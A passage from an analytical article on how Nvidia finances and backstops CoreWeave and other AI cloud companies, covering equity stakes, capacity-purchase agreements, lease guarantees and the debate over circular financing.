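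| Buyer of unsold capacity | Agreed to take what other customers don't use | September 2025 | $6.3 billion |
| Possible guarantor | Offered its "financial strength" to help obtain land, power and shells | January 2026 | None published |

The Project Osprey figure comes from Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter article on Nvidia's support for cloud companies.

CoreWeave doesn't publish what it pays Nvidia, but its forecast capital expenditure of $37–39 billion for 2026 sets an upper limit. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) summarizes Nvidia's revenue forecast of $130 billion for the last quarter of its fiscal year ending in January 2027. If Nvidia meets that forecast, its revenue for the year will be about $424 billion. Even if CoreWeave spent all of its capital expenditure on Nvidia products, it would supply only about 9% of that revenue. The true share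 is lower because CoreWeave also buys storage, AMD processors and other equipment.

### The $6.3 billion agreement

In September 2025, CoreWeave disclosed in a regulatory filing that Nvidia had agreed to buy cloud services worth $6.3 billion. The deal builds on an agreement from April 2023 and runs until 2032. Nvidia must buy any capacity that CoreWeave's customers don't use, according to Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Says Nvidia Cloud Contract Valued at $6.3 Billion* (2025). Nvidia said that large data centers take a long time to build and that the agreement guarantees computing capacity will be there when needed.

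Under the agreement, Nvidia pays for CoreWeave's leftover capacity and gets computing, not shares. This is more like insurance than an investment, since Nvidia may pay little or nothing as long as CoreWeave can sell everything it has, as it largely could in 2026. Some outlets misread the agreement. eWeek's *Nvidia Makes $2B CoreWeave Investment for AI Factories Buildout* (2026) called it a "$6.3 billion investment" that had secured a 6.6% stake.

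The $6.3 billion, spread evenly over the remaining six and a half years or so, comes to a little under $1 billion a year. At the $9.2 million per megawatt that CoreWeave earned in the third quarter of 2026, that would pay for about 100 MW, or 6% of the power it then had running. The agreement would help if CoreWeave lost one medium-sized customer, but much less if demand fell everywhere, because CoreWeave expects to pay more than $1 billion in interest in the fourth quarter of 2026 alone.

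### What has Nvidia's "financial strength" meant so far?

Neither company has disclosed a lease guarantee, a deposit or a lease in Nvidia's own name for any CoreWeave site.

Nvidia does guarantee leases for other projects, and it also signs its own leases for them. In its report for the quarter that ended July 26, 2026, Nvidia (2026) listed $3.5 billion of "land, power, and shell guarantees" for the leases of selected AI cloud companies. The notes on these guarantees don't name the companies. The cloud companies placed $712 million in escrow to cover part of Nvidia's risk.

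The January deal appears not to have produced a large new guarantee by the summer. Nvidia's guarantees for AI clouds totaled $3,530 million on January 25, the day before the announcement, and $3,529 million six months later. The total could include a new guarantee for CoreWeave only if other guarantees had shrunk by almost exactly the same amount.

Nvidia had also signed about $20 billion of data center leases, with terms of around 15 years, that it expects to reassign to other companies. The leases should begin between its 2028 and 2029 fiscal years, which would fit the timing of the later part of CoreWeave's program, but Nvidia hasn't said who will take them over.

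As of October 25, Nvidia could owe up to $118 billion under all its guarantees, including up to $105 billion for a site connected with OpenAI, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026). That leaves about $13 billion for other partners, up from $3.5 billion in July. Some of the increase could be for CoreWeave, but Parekh reports that Huang said in October that CoreWeave would not need a further backstop from Nvidia, which makes this less likely.

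Futurum Group described Nvidia in January as becoming a "co-developer" of data centers, but so far CoreWeave and its landlords have done the developing.

### Will Nvidia help pay for 2027?

Wheatley reported that Intrator expects hardware partners, including Nvidia, to help finance CoreWeave in 2027. Intrator did not say how much Nvidia would contribute or on what terms. His written statement on the third-quarter results listed other sources of funding but not suppliers, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *CoreWeave CEO reveals $9 billion in customer prepayments funding GPU buildout* (2026).

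It is unclear how much of CoreWeave's $6.9 billion of supplier credit came from Nvidia. Nvidia says it usually wants payment shortly after delivery, but sometimes gives investment-grade customers between 90 days and a year to pay. CoreWeave is rated below investment grade, so much of the credit may instead come from server makers, which buy Nvidia's chips and build them into finished systems.

Nvidia could also help finance CoreWeave without lending its own money. In its results, Nvidia said it had announced partnerships in August with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure over time, though the partners still had to sign final agreements. CoreWeave could borrow through one of these partnerships, but it has not announced such a loan. CoreWeave also did not name Nvidia as a source of money in its December funding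 package.

### The objection

The argument that the financing is circular starts with Nvidia buying CoreWeave shares or promising to rent its computers. This reassures lenders, so CoreWeave can borrow more. CoreWeave spends much of the loan on Nvidia chips, which raises Nvidia's reported sales and so supports its share price. Nvidia then has more money and more valuable shares with which to support its customers.

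Bloomberg wrote in January that such deals had lifted the valuations of AI companies and fed worries about a bubble. Venture investor Tunguz (2026) made the argument more broadly in August, calculating that Nvidia had built up $581 billion of supply commitments, power guarantees, leases and shares to support its growth. That total is a poor measure of support for customers, because nearly half of it, $279 billion, is Nvidia's commitments to its own suppliers for things such as memory and manufacturing.

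Tunguz also pointed out that Nvidia's customers were taking about 60 days to pay, up from 45. The amount they owed Nvidia rose from $38 billion to $63 billion in the first half of its fiscal year. Slower payment is also a form of credit, although it doesn't appear in any announcement.

The main danger is that the financing makes demand look larger than it is. If a cloud company orders chips because Nvidia has promised to rent them, Nvidia still records a sale. Other companies may treat that sale as evidence that people want more computing, and build more data centers. Nvidia would also lose money at the same time as its customers. This happened to telecom equipment makers such as Lucent around 2001, when phone companies they had lent to stopped repaying their loans and stopped buying equipment.

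### The replies

Huang answered in January that Nvidia was contributing only a small percentage of the money CoreWeave would need to raise. According to *Huang* (Dina, 2026), he told CNBC in October that demand was "off the charts" for "neoclouds", the specialist companies that borrow to buy Nvidia's chips and rent them out. Intrator had defended such deals in December 2025 as companies "working together" to deal with a sudden change in supply and demand.

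Huang is right about the size of the investment. CoreWeave spent $7.5 billion more cash than its operations brought in during the third quarter of 2026, according to Global Data Center Hub. At that rate, Nvidia's $2 billion would last less than four weeks. Customers paid CoreWeave $2.1 billion in advance that quarter, slightly more than Nvidia invested in January.

But each dollar of equity can fund more than a dollar of spending, because CoreWeave can add borrowed money to it. If lenders finance 70% of the servers, Nvidia's $2 billion could support purchases of about $6.7 billion, or roughly 18% of CoreWeave's spending in 2026. At that loan size, this is an upper estimate of how much Nvidia's investment adds to purchases, since CoreWeave would probably have raised some of the money elsewhere.

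Nvidia doesn't need all those purchases to profit from its investment. Its gross margin is about 75%, so if the investment led to $2.7 billion of additional chip sales, the gross profit would cover it even if the shares became worthless. By December 4, the shares Nvidia bought in January had lost about $900 million in value.

### How much of the demand comes from outside?

Nvidia's sales figures give a rough answer. The company reports sales to the largest cloud and internet companies, or "hyperscalers", separately from sales to a group that combines AI clouds with industrial companies and other businesses.

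| Quarter ending | Data center sales to hyperscalers | Sales to AI clouds, industry and other businesses | Hyperscalers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | $24.2 billion | $16.9 billion | 59% |
| April 2026 | $43.1 billion | $32.2 billion | 57% |
| July 2026 | $48.7 billion | $40.3 billion | 55% |
| October 2026 | $60.1 billion | $47.5 billion | 56% |

More than half of Nvidia's data center sales therefore go to companies that mostly pay with cash from their own businesses. Tunguz worried that sales to everyone else were growing much faster, by 25% in the July quarter against 13% for hyperscalers. In the October quarter, sales to hyperscalers grew faster, by 23% against 18%.

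Many of the businesses in the second group get no money from Nvidia, but hyperscalers rent computing to OpenAI and Anthropic, and Nvidia owns shares in both. Some of the apparently independent demand therefore depends on companies that Nvidia helps to fund.

The same problem arises with CoreWeave's customers. Microsoft and Meta can pay without Nvidia's help. OpenAI and Anthropic are closer to the circle.

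Critics are right that money flows in a circle between Nvidia and CoreWeave, but the amounts Nvidia is known to have provided are too small to explain most of CoreWeave's growth. Rising rental prices and large customer prepayments are stronger evidence of real demand than Nvidia's sales are, because customers are spending money to use the computers. This evidence doesn't show that demand will last, especially where the customers themselves depend on investors.

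### Why guarantees matter more than shares

Nvidia can't lose more than the $2 billion it paid for the shares it bought in January, about three days' profit at its July-quarter rate. Its guarantees and purchase commitments are much larger, and they cost it money mainly when its customers are in trouble.

In October, The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* compared Nvidia's role to that of a central bank. The total combined more than $7 billion of investments with $164.5 billion of guarantees and other commitments. Four items in Nvidia's July report add up to exactly the larger figure:

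| Commitment | Maximum | When Nvidia has to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantees for OpenAI's site in Ohio | $105 billion | If the tenant defaults on certain payments |
| Agreements to buy computing from AI clouds | $36 billion | If other customers don't take the capacity |
| Leases it plans to reassign | $20 billion | If nobody takes over the lease |
| Lease guarantees for AI clouds | $3.5 billion | If a cloud company defaults |

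Nearly two-thirds of the total is for one site whose tenant is OpenAI, so the headline overstates Nvidia's exposure to neoclouds. The other three items come to $59.5 billion, almost the same as Nvidia's profit for the July quarter.

The $36 billion of computing agreements comes closest to the critics' description. Nvidia records the sale when a cloud company buys the hardware, then stands ready to rent the computers itself. The cloud company can stop serving Nvidia whenever another customer offers a better price, and Nvidia sometimes receives a share of the revenue from that customer. SemiAnalysis (2026) describes such a backstop as a minimum revenue guarantee, which Nvidia introduced because financing had become one of the main obstacles to building large computing clusters. CoreWeave's $6.3 billion agreement works similarly, although it is unclear from Nvidia's notes whether the $36 billion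 includes it.

Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said in August that the "risk is limited", arguing that Nvidia could move chips to other customers and that its commitments would not all fall due together. The second point is well supported, since the computing agreements would cost Nvidia no more than $8 billion in any fiscal year through 2031 and the first phase of the Ohio site isn't due until fiscal 2029. Nvidia had made no payments under its guarantees by late October.

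Moving chips to other customers works if one cloud company fails during a shortage. In a general slump, Nvidia would have to find new users while many companies were trying to rent out idle computers. It would also sell fewer chips. If its customers outside the hyperscalers halved their purchases, Nvidia would lose about $24 billion of revenue per quarter, several times the quarterly cost of the computing agreements.

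A slump that Nvidia could survive might leave CoreWeave unable to refinance its debt. CoreWeave owed $46.9 billion in September, while Nvidia made a profit of nearly $60 billion in a single quarter. Nvidia's only published obligation to rescue CoreWeave is to buy its unsold capacity.

### Nvidia's deals with other cloud companies

Nvidia has made similar arrangements with CoreWeave's rivals:

| Company | Nvidia's investment | Other support | Planned capacity |
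|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | $2 billion in January 2026 | $6.3 billion agreement to buy unsold capacity | More than 5 GW by 2030 |
| Nebius | $2 billion, announced in March 2026 | None included here | More than 5 GW by the end of 2030 |
| IREN | Right to buy up to $2.1 billion of shares | $3.4 billion, five-year computing contract | Up to 5 GW |
| Firmus, Australia | Part of its last three funding rounds | Backstop for about $15 billion of servers | Not included here |

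CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN have almost the same target, so the 5 GW announced in January looks like a standard size for Nvidia's partnerships and is weak evidence of CoreWeave's abilities. If all three succeeded, they would open about 15 GW of data centers. At Huang's figure of $60 billion of Nvidia hardware per gigawatt, Nvidia would make about $900 billion in sales, compared with its investments of about $6 billion.

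Parekh argues that Nvidia wants customers other than Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, which buy its chips while designing their own. The terms of the deals support his argument. Nvidia gave guarantees in Ohio in return for a promise that the site would house only Nvidia AI equipment, with limited exceptions. Kress said Nvidia would focus on sites where lasting demand could support "multiple generations of Nvidia compute", according to Jon Peddie Research.

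Nvidia has also limited its guarantees. *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center* (Patrizio, 2026) reports that the company cut its proposed guarantee for the Ohio site from as much as $250 billion to less than $120 billion. In November, Kress said the guarantee would apply only once financing, land, power and computing purchases were underway (Technopolis News, *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply*, 2026). Under terms like these, a guarantee can make a nearly complete plan cheaper to finance, but it won't help a project that has no site or lender.

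Nvidia's support for the whole sector has drawbacks as well as benefits for CoreWeave. In October, Nvidia was discussing a further investment in Firmus, which had just abandoned its stock market listing. Parekh reports that Intrator privately blamed younger companies such as Firmus for damaging the sector's reputation. Nvidia is also helping neoclouds find sites with available power, so it may be strengthening the companies that compete with CoreWeave for finished buildings, which are what CoreWeave most needs.
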